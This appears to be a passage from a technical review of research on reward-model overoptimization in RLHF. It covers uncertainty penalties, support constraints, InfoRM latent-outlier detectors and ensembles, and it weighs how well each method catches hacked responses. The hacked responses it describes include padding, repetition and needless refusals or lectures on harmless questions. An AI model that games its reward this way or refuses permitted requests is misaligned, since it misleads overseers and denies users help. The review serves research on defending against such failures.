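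Some of the rise is also a mathematical necessity. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the score itself gives

√(eᵀM⁻¹e) ≥ ŵᵀe / √(ŵᵀMŵ)

so a response can't have a high score without at least some uncertainty. As PPO pushes scores up, this minimum rises in proportion, whether or not the responses deserve their scores. In the example above, the minimum for C is 0.49, which is nearly all of its penalty. In a real reward model with thousands of features, the minimum may be far below the actual uncertainty.

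Zhang and colleagues also tried a Gaussian process, another standard way to estimate uncertainty, on the same features. On the summarization data, its uncertainty rose considerably between steps 100 and 500, while the proxy and gold scores still agreed. By that measure, the policy's responses had apparently become unfamiliar without becoming overrated. The researchers chose their own estimate mainly because it stayed low during those steps. That is a sensible engineering choice, but it makes the match between their estimate and the gap between proxy and gold scores less impressive, because they used the gap to help pick the estimate.

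### Adversarial policy optimization

AdvPO doesn't penalize each response separately. It trains the policy against an imagined adversary who may choose any weights in the ellipsoid and picks those that make the policy look worst relative to a set of reference responses, such as the ones annotators preferred. If g is the policy's average feature list minus the reference responses' average, the policy's worst-case advantage is

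gᵀŵ − b√(gᵀM⁻¹g)

The penalty on an average difference is never larger than the average of the individual penalties. Suppose half of a policy's responses differ from the references by +3 in the rarely covered feature of the example and half differ by −3. A per-response penalty would take 1.5 points off each, while AdvPO would take off nothing because the differences cancel. AdvPO therefore penalizes a drift that many responses share, as one would expect when a policy learns an exploit, more heavily than variety among responses.

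For the main evaluation, Zhang and colleagues used reward models trained on human preferences and restored a KL penalty of 0.05. They tested the methods on 200 dialogue prompts and 100 posts to summarize. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses in both orders, and three people decided the cases where its two judgments conflicted or it declared a tie. The table gives the percentages of wins and losses for the first-named method.

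| Comparison | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Per-response uncertainty penalty against ordinary PPO | 33.5 to 27 | 50 to 30 |
| AdvPO against ordinary PPO | 31 to 20 | 75 to 18 |
| AdvPO against PPO with reference responses | 35.5 to 25 | 55 to 39 |
| AdvPO against per-response uncertainty penalty | 36 to 24.5 | 67 to 30 |

The third row is the fairest test of the uncertainty estimate, because both methods use the reference responses and only AdvPO uses uncertainty. AdvPO still wins, but its lead on summaries is 16 points (with a standard error of roughly 10, from 100 posts), compared with 57 against ordinary PPO. Much of the 57-point lead therefore probably comes from having good summaries to imitate.

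Uncertainty stayed stable under AdvPO and rose under ordinary PPO. This is little evidence about exploits, because AdvPO, like UWO, discourages uncertainty. The researchers also chose b from four values partly by checking whether uncertainty leveled off, and in the main evaluation they skipped AdvPO checkpoints where it was still rising.

### A distribution for every response

The Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model (PURM) of Sun and colleagues learns its uncertainty from the labels. For each response the head outputs two numbers, the mean μ and standard deviation s of a normal distribution over possible rewards. The Bradley-Terry probability then becomes an average over the possible differences z between the two rewards:

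P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = E[σ(z)], where z is normal with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance s₁² + s₂²

Training narrows the distributions when their means rank a pair correctly and widens them when the means rank it incorrectly. If the preferred response's mean is 2 points higher, increasing the standard deviation of z from 0 to 2 lowers the probability of the recorded label from 88% to under 80%. If its mean is 2 points lower, the same change raises the probability from 12% to over 20%. The model therefore learns a large s for the kinds of response it tends to rank incorrectly in training, often because the labels are inconsistent. For responses unlike any in the data, the loss doesn't push s in either direction, so the value of s depends on how the network extrapolates.

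Sun and colleagues nonetheless found higher uncertainty on unfamiliar data. PURM's uncertainty was 48 to 110% higher on the mathematics, legal, Chinese and Japanese datasets than on ordinary chat, while their ensemble's disagreement was about the same on those datasets as on chat. When they reversed some of the training labels, PURM's uncertainty rose until half were reversed and fell after that, as one would expect from a measure of label noise. Neither test included exploited responses.

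PURM's penalty is a multiple of the average overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of many other responses, so it depends on the means as well as on s. The researchers measure overlap with the Bhattacharyya coefficient (0 for no overlap, 1 for identical distributions). They chose overlap because a response with a wide distribution can still be clearly better or worse than the others if its mean is far from theirs. This weakens the penalty as a defense against exploitation, because a confident overestimate can raise a response's reward and also reduce its penalty. Suppose all other responses have a mean of 0, and every standard deviation is 1. The overlap is then e^(−μ²/8), which is 0.61 for a response with a mean of 2 and 0.14 for one with a mean of 4. At the penalty weight that worked best, 10, an error that raises a response's mean from 2 to 4 also cuts its penalty from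 6.1 points to 1.4. The penalty resists such an error only if s grows as well. With a mean of 4 and an s of 4, the overlap is 0.54.

PURM delayed the onset of overoptimization by 50% compared with an ordinary reward model, and the policy reached a higher peak. The penalty accounts for some of this improvement, because setting its weight to zero brought performance back to roughly that of the ordinary model. But penalizing s directly worked less well than penalizing overlap, so the benefit doesn't come only from avoiding responses with wide distributions.

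During PURM's training, average uncertainty first rose and then declined, dropping sharply between steps 200 and 300 while the reward was climbing quickly. Sun and colleagues interpret this as exploration followed by exploitation, meaning that the policy settled on a strategy that works. The decline is hard to interpret because the policy was being penalized for uncertainty, and the curve doesn't clearly signal exploitation of the reward model. Their examples of exploited responses come from the policy trained with the ordinary reward model and are given without uncertainty values. Asked how much alcohol is safe to drink per day, that policy lectured on why the question was inappropriate. One of the four preference datasets concerned safety, so such lectures may have closely resembled the reward model's training data.

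### How large should the penalty be?

In AdvPO and PURM, the size of the penalty is a setting that researchers tune. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a size from the KL-penalized objective. They treat a response's reward as a random quantity with distribution p, and imagine an adversary who can replace p with a more pessimistic distribution Q at a cost of τ times the KL divergence between them. The effective reward is the worst the adversary can do:

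min over Q of { E_Q[r] + τ · KL(Q ‖ p) } = −τ log E_p[e^(−r/τ)]

If p is normal with mean μ and variance s², this simplifies to μ − s²/(2τ), where τ is the KL coefficient. Several earlier methods are special cases. A very large τ gives the plain mean, a τ close to zero gives the lowest score in an ensemble, and a normal p gives uncertainty-weighted optimization with λ = 1/(2τ).

The formula is sensitive to its assumptions about the posterior, the distribution p that represents what the data leave open about the reward. One assumption is that the posterior is normal. For the response in the earlier ensemble example, with scores of 5, 1, 2, 1.5 and 3, the simplified formula gives 1.5 at τ = 1, the same as UWO, and the exact expression gives 1.85. At τ = 0.1, the exact expression gives 1.16, but the simplified formula gives −7.5, far below the lowest score in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues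 point out that the simplified formula is too pessimistic at small τ. KL coefficients are often small in practice. The 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used with PPO would imply a λ of 50, but they chose 0.1 and 0.5.

The posterior's spread must also match the reward model's actual uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues note that standard training makes this harder because it gives a 51% preference and a 99% preference the same label. With five ensemble members, the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% even if everything else is right. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues also use one coefficient for both the policy's KL penalty and the adversary's, though they say the two needn't be equal.

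The minus sign in the derivation comes from wanting protection against the worst case, and the derivation doesn't show that uncertain responses tend to be overrated. A second derivation in the same paper treats policy training as Bayesian inference and gives μ + s²/(2τ), so uncertainty raises the effective reward. Averaging the usual objective over the posterior gives μ, with no adjustment for uncertainty. If the posterior is correct, a response's expected true reward is its posterior mean, however wide the distribution. The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't test whether exploited responses have wide posteriors.

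### Discounting rewards under an explicit assumption

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, assumes the empirical claim as part of the method. The assumption is that the expected size of the reward's error is at most f(σ_m, σ_h), where σ_m is the disagreement among several estimates of an action's long-run value, σ_h is the disagreement among annotators, and f increases with both. The method gives less weight to rewards when either kind of disagreement is high. Unlike AdvPO and PURM, it needs an ensemble, and Singha tests it on grid worlds and simulated walking robots instead of language models.

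The discount reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6%, and safety violations stayed near zero when Singha added 10 to 30% noise to the annotations. These results show that the discount can help, at least in small environments, but they are poor evidence for the assumption in language models. There, it would mean that a response can't be badly overrated if the value estimates agree with one another and so do the annotators. The padded answer C could easily be a counterexample. The annotators were also simulated, so how much they disagreed about an exploit depended on how Singha had programmed them.

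### Staying within the support of the data

Behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO) uses a yes-or-no test instead of a graded uncertainty. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) test whether the process that produced the preference data could have written the response. They add a second output to the reward model that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in those data. A token is supported if its predicted probability is above zero, and a response is unsupported if it contains any unsupported token. A language model's predicted probabilities are almost never exactly zero, so in practice the cutoff has to be a very small probability instead.

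During training, BSPO assigns any unsupported token the lowest possible value, r_min / (1 − γ), where r_min is the smallest reward and γ is the discount on future rewards. Supported tokens keep their ordinary values as long as the policy chooses only supported tokens afterwards. Dai and colleagues prove that the procedure converges to the best policy within the support. They see this as an advantage over uncertainty penalties, ensembles and the KL penalty, because those methods also constrain the policy where the reward model is accurate.

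In their experiments, BSPO prevented overoptimization better than the alternatives they tried. They also tested the premise more directly than was done for the other methods, by sorting individual responses into supported and unsupported ones. They paired responses that the policy wrote during reinforcement learning with the initial model's answers to the same prompts, then checked whether the proxy and gold models preferred the same response. The two models agreed in 75.91% of the comparisons involving supported responses, about as often as on ordinary test data, and in 58.10% of those involving unsupported ones. The share of unsupported responses grew during training.

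The gap of almost 18 points is good evidence that reward models make more mistakes outside the support of their data, but it is less clear how much of overoptimization this explains. The proxy was still wrong about 24% of the time on supported responses, so most of its mistakes were on supported responses unless unsupported ones made up more than about 36% of the total. Accuracy also counts underrated responses as mistakes, while exploitation involves only overrated ones. Finally, unsupported responses became more common later in training, so the policy wrote many of them after it had been selecting for the proxy's errors for longer. That selection would lower the proxy's accuracy even without any change in support.

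Length could also explain some of the gap. If each token independently had a 0.1% chance of being unsupported, about 10% of 100-token responses would contain at least one unsupported token, compared with 63% of 1,000-token responses. A reward model that overrates long answers would then be less accurate on unsupported responses even if the unsupported tokens themselves caused no errors.

Checking one token at a time can also miss exploits made of ordinary parts. Each sentence of padding in answer C may be a likely continuation of the one before it. Repetition is even harder to catch this way, because once a sentence has appeared three times, a language model often assigns the highest probability to a fourth appearance.

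## The case from latent outliers: information-bottleneck reward models

A distance penalty can respond only to features in the reward model's internal representation. AdvPO uses the features of an ordinary reward model, which number in the thousands and may have little to do with people's preferences. In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead trained a reward model to compress each response into a short list of numbers that predicts annotators' choices and retains little else. In this compressed space, responses with obvious signs of exploitation lay far from the SFT model's responses. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) extended the finding to four language models and fifteen datasets, and used it to build a penalty and a warning signal.

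Along with BSPO's comparison of supported and unsupported responses, this is the most direct evidence that exploited responses look out-of-distribution, because it classifies individual responses instead of tracking averages over training. But the pattern holds in one specially trained kind of reward model, and not reliably in an ordinary one.

### What the bottleneck keeps

The method comes from information theory, in which the mutual information I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Write X for the responses in a comparison, Y for the annotator's label and Z for the compressed representation. The reward model, which is also called InfoRM, maximizes

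I(Z; Y) − β · I(X; Z | Y)

The first term is the information that Z provides about which response the annotator preferred. The second is the information Z contains about the responses beyond what the label conveys, and β sets how heavily training penalizes it. For example, knowing whether an answer about cactus soil mentions perlite would help someone identify the answer but probably wouldn't help them guess which of two answers people prefer. Keeping that detail in Z would then add to the penalty without increasing the first term, so training should drop it.

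Nobody can compute these terms exactly for text, so the researchers maximize a lower bound. An encoder turns each response into a normal distribution over Z, with a mean m and a standard deviation s in each of 128 or 256 dimensions. Training draws a point from that distribution, and a second, smaller network (the decoder) converts the point into a score. For a preferred response with score r_w and a rejected one with score r_l, the objective is

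log σ(r_w − r_l) − β · (KL_w + KL_l)

The first part is the ordinary Bradley-Terry objective. The KL terms measure how far each response's distribution is from a standard normal distribution, which is the same for every response and so carries no information. A dimension with mean m and standard deviation s has a penalty of ½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²). With m = 0 and s = 1, the penalty is zero and the dimension is pure noise. With m = 2 and s = 0.5, the dimension records something fairly precise about the response, and the penalty is 2.3 nats, or 0.23 after multiplying by a β of 0.1, the setting that worked best. Training keeps such a dimension only if it improves the predictions by more than that.

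"Irrelevant" here means irrelevant to the labels. If longer answers were usually preferred, length predicts the labels, and the training objective favors keeping it unless other recorded features already contain the same information. Miao and colleagues found that policies trained on InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than policies trained on a standard reward model. The bottleneck therefore seems to remove some length bias, but the objective doesn't guarantee this.

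The 2024 paper also includes a simulation in which a 7-billion-parameter gold model scores the responses of a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Under PPO against a standard 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, the gold score eventually fell while the proxy score rose. With InfoRM, both kept rising, whether the labels were clean or 25% of them were wrong. The wrong labels were random, as in Coste and colleagues' experiment, and compression should be best at removing random errors. A mistake that annotators make systematically would help predict their labels, so compression would keep it.

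The design also determines which exploits a distance measure could find. The decoder's only input is Z, so a response's score depends entirely on its Z. An exploited response might score high because its Z combines features in a way not found in good responses, and it can then be an outlier. But if its Z matches a good response's, no distance computed from Z can separate the two. For example, a distance measure would miss padding that the reward model can't distinguish from detail.

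### Mahalanobis distance and the outlier test

The 2025 paper measures how far a response lies from the SFT model's responses by the Mahalanobis distance:

D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the SFT responses' representations. Dividing by the covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where SFT responses hardly vary. AdvPO's penalty has the same form, but its matrix comes from the preference data.

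If the SFT representations follow a normal distribution in d dimensions, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. This gives each response a p-value, the probability that an SFT response would lie at least as far out. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of the policy's responses whose p-value is below a threshold such as 0.01.

In an invented two-dimensional example, the SFT responses have a mean of zero in both dimensions, standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and no correlation between the dimensions. With two dimensions, p is e^(−D²/2).

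| Response | Position | Straight-line distance from the mean | D² | p | Outlier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | 4.0 | 4 | 0.135 | No |
| B | (3, 1) | 3.2 | 6.25 | 0.044 | No |
| C | (0, 2) | 2.0 | 16 | 0.0003 | Yes |

C is the closest to the mean by ordinary distance, but it is the only outlier because SFT responses almost never move that far in the second dimension. If a policy produced 1,000 responses and 130 were outliers like C, its MOP would be 13%. The SFT model's own responses should have a MOP of about 1%, so only the excess over 1% indicates a change.

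The test is less sensitive in 128 dimensions. A typical SFT response has a D² of about 128, and p doesn't fall below 0.01 until D² reaches about 168. If a response is typical in 127 directions, the test flags it only when it is more than 6 standard deviations from the mean in the last one. So an exploit could push a single feature well beyond its normal range without being flagged. The test more easily catches a response that is somewhat odd in many ways at once.

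### Where the hacked responses lie

For the main experiments, Miao and colleagues fine-tuned each language model on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations shared by users. They trained the reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and optimized the policies with PPO. They had no gold score, so they used GPT-4 to label which of the policy's responses were "hacked". They instructed it to look for severe repetition, overcautious refusals of harmless requests, and answers that strayed far from the question. One hacked response answers a question about weird Christmas traditions and then adds several lines of good wishes, including "Have fun and stay curious". Another explains what soil cacti need, wishes the user luck, and then starts again with advice on moving a succulent outdoors.

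The hacked responses lay far from the SFT responses, while the policy's other responses overlapped with the SFT ones. This held on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and on all fifteen datasets. The researchers present this in plots, from which a developer can't work out what share of hacked responses the test would catch or how many sound ones it would flag. Some of the plots use t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions and preserves neighborhoods but not the distances between clusters. The histograms of Mahalanobis distance avoid that problem and show the same separation. In the 2024 paper, the outliers also persisted when Miao and colleagues varied β and the number of dimensions.

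Other distance measures did much worse. In a test with Llama 2 on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, Euclidean (straight-line) distances for the hacked, normal and SFT responses overlapped heavily, and cosine distances were close to zero for nearly all responses. The hacked responses were therefore like C in the example. They differed from SFT responses in ways that SFT responses rarely differ from each other, though they weren't especially far away in absolute terms. That seems plausible for an answer with two paragraphs of farewells, because SFT answers vary enormously in subject and detail, but nearly all of them end once they have done what was asked.

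The SFT model's responses range from poor to good, so a policy can improve a lot by moving toward the better end of that range without leaving it. This may explain why the sound responses stayed with the SFT cluster, even though the space is supposed to encode what people prefer and the policy had been training to produce it.

### Outliers during training

With a standard reward model, MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. The policy's win rate against the SFT model, as judged by GPT-4, fell later in training.

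The 2024 paper used an earlier measure, the Cluster Separation Index. It groups the policy's responses into clusters, takes the Euclidean distance from each cluster's center to the nearest SFT response, and adds up these distances weighted by cluster size. On Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. Euclidean distance did badly in the later test, but the two results can both be right because the index measures distance to the nearest SFT response rather than to the mean.

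A sudden jump in MOP doesn't necessarily mean that the policy has just discovered an exploit. If SFT responses are exactly normal in 128 dimensions and all the policy's responses drift steadily in one direction, MOP is about 1% at the start, 9% after a shift of 4 standard deviations, 40% after 6 and 86% after 8. The first half of the drift raises MOP by about 8 percentage points, and the second half raises it by about 77. A sharp rise in MOP is therefore compatible with the smooth decline in gold scores that Gao and colleagues found.

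The researchers also used MOP to decide when to stop training. A policy trained on the standard reward model and stopped when MOP indicated a problem had a higher win rate than one trained to the end or one trained with a KL penalty. The win rates don't depend on the compressed space, so this result is useful evidence that outliers appear at about the time quality falls. It doesn't establish that the outliers are the responses whose quality fell, because that claim rests on GPT-4's labels.

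### Penalizing the distance

The penalty, called information-bottleneck latent (IBL) regularization, subtracts γ · D from the reward. At γ = 0.1, the value that worked best, the penalty is about 1.1 points for a typical response in 128 dimensions and about 2.3 for a response twice as far out. The table shows the percentages of wins and losses, as judged by GPT-4, for policies trained on InfoRM with this penalty. The remaining comparisons were ties.

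| Policy | Against no penalty, helpfulness | Against no penalty, harmlessness | Against a KL penalty, helpfulness | Against a KL penalty, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28.2 to 24.2 | 39.2 to 16.3 | 57.0 to 13.0 | 30.0 to 24.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8 to 20.8 | 43.6 to 17.9 | 62.4 to 16.8 | 32.0 to 26.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.5 to 19.4 | 42.0 to 20.3 | 50.7 to 15.9 | 33.3 to 27.2 |
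| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.5 to 28.1 | 34.8 to 19.6 | 51.2 to 17.0 | 31.6 to 27.5 |

The first two columns of results fit the researchers' account well. InfoRM alone eliminated visible hacking on the helpfulness prompts, and the penalty added little there. Some hacking remained on the harmlessness prompts, where the penalty helped much more. When the researchers changed the mix of training prompts to reduce the risk of hacking, the penalty's lead on harmlessness shrank to 28.5 against 19.8. If the penalty merely made training more stable, there would be less reason to expect it to help most where there was the most hacking.

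The comparison with the KL penalty gives less support to the idea that latent distance is a special signature of exploitation. On the harmlessness prompts, where there was still hacking to prevent, IBL led by only 4 to 6 points. Its big leads came on the helpfulness prompts. The KL penalty, which doesn't use the reward model's representation, apparently suppressed hacking nearly as well but also held back good changes. Miao and colleagues explain the difference in much the same way, saying that KL restricts the policy token by token while IBL lets it reword an answer as long as the representation stays ordinary. That is a good practical reason to use IBL, but it has more to do with how much the penalty holds back good changes than with how many exploits it catches.

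The bottleneck alone didn't make the reward model safe to optimize either. On Qwen's harmlessness prompts, InfoRM without any penalty lost to a standard reward model with a KL penalty, 29.7 to 37.8.

### The penalty as pessimism

The 2025 paper contains a proof that IBL is equivalent to pessimistic reinforcement learning, the strategy behind lower-confidence-bound rewards. The proof follows the derivation of AdvPO's penalty, with three changes:

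1. The bound on the weights depends on the differences between paired responses, which avoids the problem with AdvPO's matrix.
2. The proof assumes that the paired responses are independent draws from the SFT model and that their features average zero. The covariance of the differences is then about twice the SFT covariance, so the SFT covariance can replace it.
3. The penalty measures distance from the SFT mean instead of the origin.

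The weak point is the assumption that responses are independent draws from the SFT model. Miao and colleagues justify it by saying that developers typically build preference data from SFT responses, but in their experiments they trained the SFT model on ShareGPT and used comparisons from Anthropic, whose models wrote the responses. Paired responses also answer the same prompt, so they aren't independent. If half the variance of a feature comes from the prompt, the differences have only half the variance that the proof assumes, and the data constrain that feature's weight less than the penalty implies. The proof also assumes a linear score, but InfoRM's decoder isn't linear.

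Like the earlier derivations, the proof leaves open whether exploited responses are the ones that lie far out.

### Outliers to which reward model?

The researchers did not find the same pattern in a standard reward model's representation. Responses were more scattered there, and outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. Both papers conclude that the detector works only with InfoRM, and they attribute this to InfoRM's more compact space.

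In the 2024 paper's main plots, the policy had trained against a standard reward model, and Miao and colleagues then passed its responses through InfoRM. The hacked responses were outliers in InfoRM, which the policy had not been exploiting, but not reliably outliers in the kind of reward model it had exploited. This suggests that a suitably trained second reward model can flag these exploits as unusual, which is more encouraging for monitoring than Zhang and colleagues' result with a separate small ensemble. The finding gives much less support to the idea that exploits work by taking a reward model outside its training distribution.

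The Llama 2 results include some exploits of InfoRM itself. Policies trained on it still produced hacked responses to harmlessness prompts, though far fewer, and these also lay away from the SFT cluster.

The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to the standard model. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model has thousands of features, and estimating such a large covariance matrix requires many responses. A better test would first reduce the standard representation to 128 dimensions by an ordinary method. If the outliers then appeared, they would be due to having fewer dimensions, not to which information the bottleneck keeps.

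### Far from the SFT model, or from the data?

InfoRM's outliers are far from the SFT model's responses, but they may still be close to the preference data. Excessive caution could be an example. A model fine-tuned on ShareGPT seldom refuses ordinary requests, so a policy that refuses them will stand out from it. But the reward model was trained on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, in which annotators probably preferred many refusals. A needless refusal may therefore be very similar to responses that annotators preferred, in which case high confidence in its reward score would be justified even though InfoRM would count it as a latent outlier.

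Repetition and endless farewells are more likely to be far from both. The published plots don't separate the three faults, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes to the pattern.

### What counts as hacked

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the same labelling method in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* and reported that people agreed with over 95% of GPT-4's labels. This is good evidence that GPT-4 applies the criteria correctly, but it doesn't show that the criteria cover enough faults. The three they cover are all conspicuous, and a response with a conspicuous fault is likely to be unusual in almost any representation that records style.

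The list leaves out factual errors, such as the one in a showcase answer from the 2025 paper. In response to a question about how people discovered that the Earth is round, the policy trained with the researchers' method repeats the popular myth that the medieval Church believed the Earth was flat. The accompanying comment describes the answer as "the most comprehensive and informative". GPT-4 would have no grounds to label the answer hacked, because it isn't repetitive, overcautious or off the subject. The error may not be an exploit, as the SFT model's answer also gets the history wrong. But if optimization did encourage such confident falsehoods, they would count as normal responses, and the detector would be counted as correct for placing them inside the SFT cluster.

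The 2024 simulation had gold scores, so the researchers could have tested the claim without a list of faults by checking whether the responses with the largest gap between proxy and gold scores were outliers. They used GPT-4's labels for the outlier analysis instead.

Two steps in the detector also help separate the groups. Before computing MOP, Miao and colleagues apply a mapping that preserves local structure, partly because it makes hacked responses easier to distinguish. They also keep only the SFT responses inside a high-probability ellipsoid, so that the remaining ones are closer to a normal distribution. Both steps are reasonable in a practical tool, but removing unusual SFT responses makes the reference cluster tighter. The nominal 1% false-alarm rate may therefore no longer hold, and some unusual but good responses will look more extreme than they are.

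Some later comparisons are also circular. To save money, the researchers judged how well rival reward models resisted hacking by counting outliers in InfoRM's space, which assumes that outliers indicate hacking. The low outlier counts under IBL are weak evidence for the same reason as the stable uncertainty under AdvPO.

### Other internal signatures

The size of a reward model's internal representation may also matter. With a linear head, doubling every number in the representation doubles its contribution to the score, so a large norm (overall size) can produce an extreme score without any change in direction. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that Bradley-Terry training spreads these norms too widely. They identified this as the main source of "over-optimization", which they define as a reward model's failure to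 generalize to new inputs. Their remedy penalizes abnormally large rewards during the reward model's training, which narrows the spread. Their definition doesn't refer to exploited responses, so the result suggests one reason some scores are too extreme, but testing the signature would require checking whether exploited responses have unusual norms.

The energy-loss paper, which has the same lead author as the two InfoRM papers, reports a sign of hacking in the policy instead. It measures the size of the policy's internal state before and after the final layer by adding up the absolute values of the state's entries. "Energy loss" is the first sum minus the second, averaged over the tokens of a response. In several language models, energy loss rose throughout training, mostly because the second sum shrank, and it rose most in the responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacked.

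The theory behind this is incomplete. One theorem gives an upper limit on how much a response depends on its prompt. The limit falls as energy loss rises toward a threshold, which by the paper's definitions is the average energy loss, and then rises again beyond it. Hacked responses stand out for their above-average energy loss, so they fall in the range where the limit is rising. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the effect beyond the threshold is an open question, and they offer a second theorem based on the size of the final state.

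Penalizing changes in energy loss while training Llama 3 8B on a standard reward model beat InfoRM by 40% to 21% on helpfulness and 48% to 20% on harmlessness. It also reduced the number of outliers in InfoRM's latent space, even though the penalty didn't use that space. This is better evidence that energy-loss changes and latent outliers have a common cause than IBL's effect on its own outliers could be. Still, almost any restraint on the policy might reduce both, and the two lines of work share their labelling method and much of their setup, so neither independently confirms the other.

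*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), by a separate group, reports that the policy's deeper layers contain information about response quality. Responses with the same preference label had more similar internal states than responses with different labels, and the gap grew with depth. The group fed these states into the reward model and kept updating its final layers during training, which raised win rates by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points on a general instruction benchmark. But the updates use no new human judgements. They treat the highest-scoring response in each group as the winner and the lowest-scoring as the loser, so an exploit that the reward model already ranks first becomes a training example of a good response.

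A signature can also help detect exploits that don't look unfamiliar. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, a 2026 paper, trains a classifier on the internal states of two versions of a language model, one fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking and the other on ordinary instructions. Because the classifier learns the internal patterns of known hacks, it could recognize them even if they were well within the distribution. However, it requires examples of hacking in advance, whereas the appeal of an outlier test is that it needs none.

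## The case against: errors that every reward model in the ensemble shares

If every member of an ensemble overrates a response by the same amount, neither averaging the scores nor penalizing their spread will help. The main evidence that optimization finds such responses comes from a study by Eisenstein and colleagues at Google, which both sides cite. Consistent with the case from ensembles, the reward models' scores spread further apart as training went on. But policies trained on a whole ensemble still learned the same bad behaviors as policies trained on its individual members.

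### Twenty-five reward models for each task

The team built its reward models from T5, a family of Google language models. It pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five at each size differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of web text used for pretraining. For each task, the team then fine-tuned every model five times with different seeds, which gave it 25 reward models of each size.

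They could then compare two kinds of five-member ensemble. In a fine-tuning ensemble, as in Coste and colleagues' experiments, all members start from one pretrained network. In a pretraining ensemble, each member starts from a different one. There were three tasks:

- **Reddit summaries**, with reward models trained on human comparisons.
- **Dialogue**, with reward models trained on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons.
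- **News summaries**, with a reward for factual consistency. These reward models learned from single labelled examples, not comparisons, to judge whether one text follows from another.

The researchers optimized policies by best-of-n, with n up to 64 for Reddit summaries and 32 for dialogue, and by PPO with several strengths of KL penalty. One evaluator was a T5-XXL reward model, with about 11 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the same data as the smaller reward models. Because this larger model might share the smaller models' errors, they also used PaLM 2 Large, which was not trained on the preference data, to compare responses.

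### Agreement on held-out data, disagreement after optimization

The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. The largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores diverged once Eisenstein and colleagues used one of them to select or train on responses. The researchers call this underspecification, meaning that the training data do not determine how a model behaves on other inputs, so models that test equally well can behave differently in use.

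The 3-billion-parameter reward models gave an unselected Reddit summary an average score of 0.67. When one of them was used for best-of-n selection with 64 summaries, it scored its own picks at 2.88. Reward models built on the same pretrained network scored those picks at 2.63, and reward models built on other networks scored them at 2.35. The improvement was therefore only about three quarters as large when measured by models with different pretraining. The missing quarter is the kind of error an ensemble can remove. The rest could be real quality, shared error or some of each, and we can't tell which from these reward models' scores.

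The researchers sampled five summaries per prompt every 2,000 steps of PPO training and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell during training, most sharply under weak KL penalties. It was substantially lower for pairs with different pretraining.

This is good evidence that reward models disagree more about an optimized policy's output, but not quite evidence that they disagree about exploits. The reward models may all give inflated scores to five long, padded summaries of one post and still rank them in different orders. Reinforcement learning also tends to make a policy's responses to a prompt more alike, and the ranking of five nearly identical summaries is mostly noise.

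The ensembles did help, and pretraining ensembles helped more than fine-tuning ensembles. With the largest reward models and best-of-64, Reddit summaries chosen by a pretraining ensemble beat the SFT model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for a fine-tuning ensemble and 85.3% for a single reward model. PaLM 2 also rated single reward models significantly worse than ensembles on both Reddit summaries and dialogue, though the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on dialogue.

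The benefit was larger under PPO, where there was more hacking to prevent. The table gives the XXL evaluator's average score for dialogue policies trained with the smallest reward models. Both ensembles use the mean of their members' scores.

| Weight of the KL penalty | Single reward model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
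| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Every column falls in the last row, so no ensemble prevented overoptimization here, but the drop was far smaller for the pretraining ensemble. With larger reward models, the XXL evaluator's scores for policies trained on pretraining ensembles did not fall. PaLM 2's evaluations were less favorable, with more cases in which the win rate declined as the policy moved away from the SFT model. The XXL evaluator, which was fine-tuned on the same comparisons as the reward models, had apparently given some exploits a good score. In other studies too, a "gold" reward model trained on the same data as the proxies can make an ensemble look safer than it is.

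### Penalizing disagreement rarely beat averaging

If disagreement reliably marks exploited responses, penalizing it should work better than simply averaging the models' scores. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with two conservative rules, the mean minus one standard deviation and the lowest score. They handled the arbitrary constants in the scores by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each comparison toward a sum of zero. The table shows the win rates of pretraining ensembles against the SFT model under best-of-n, as judged by the XXL evaluator.

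| Task and size of each reward model | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 220 million | 72.1% | 73.1% | 72.7% |
| Reddit, 770 million | 85.0% | 84.7% | 84.1% |
| Reddit, 3 billion | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.3% |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 75.2% | 74.8% | 74.1% |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 79.2% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
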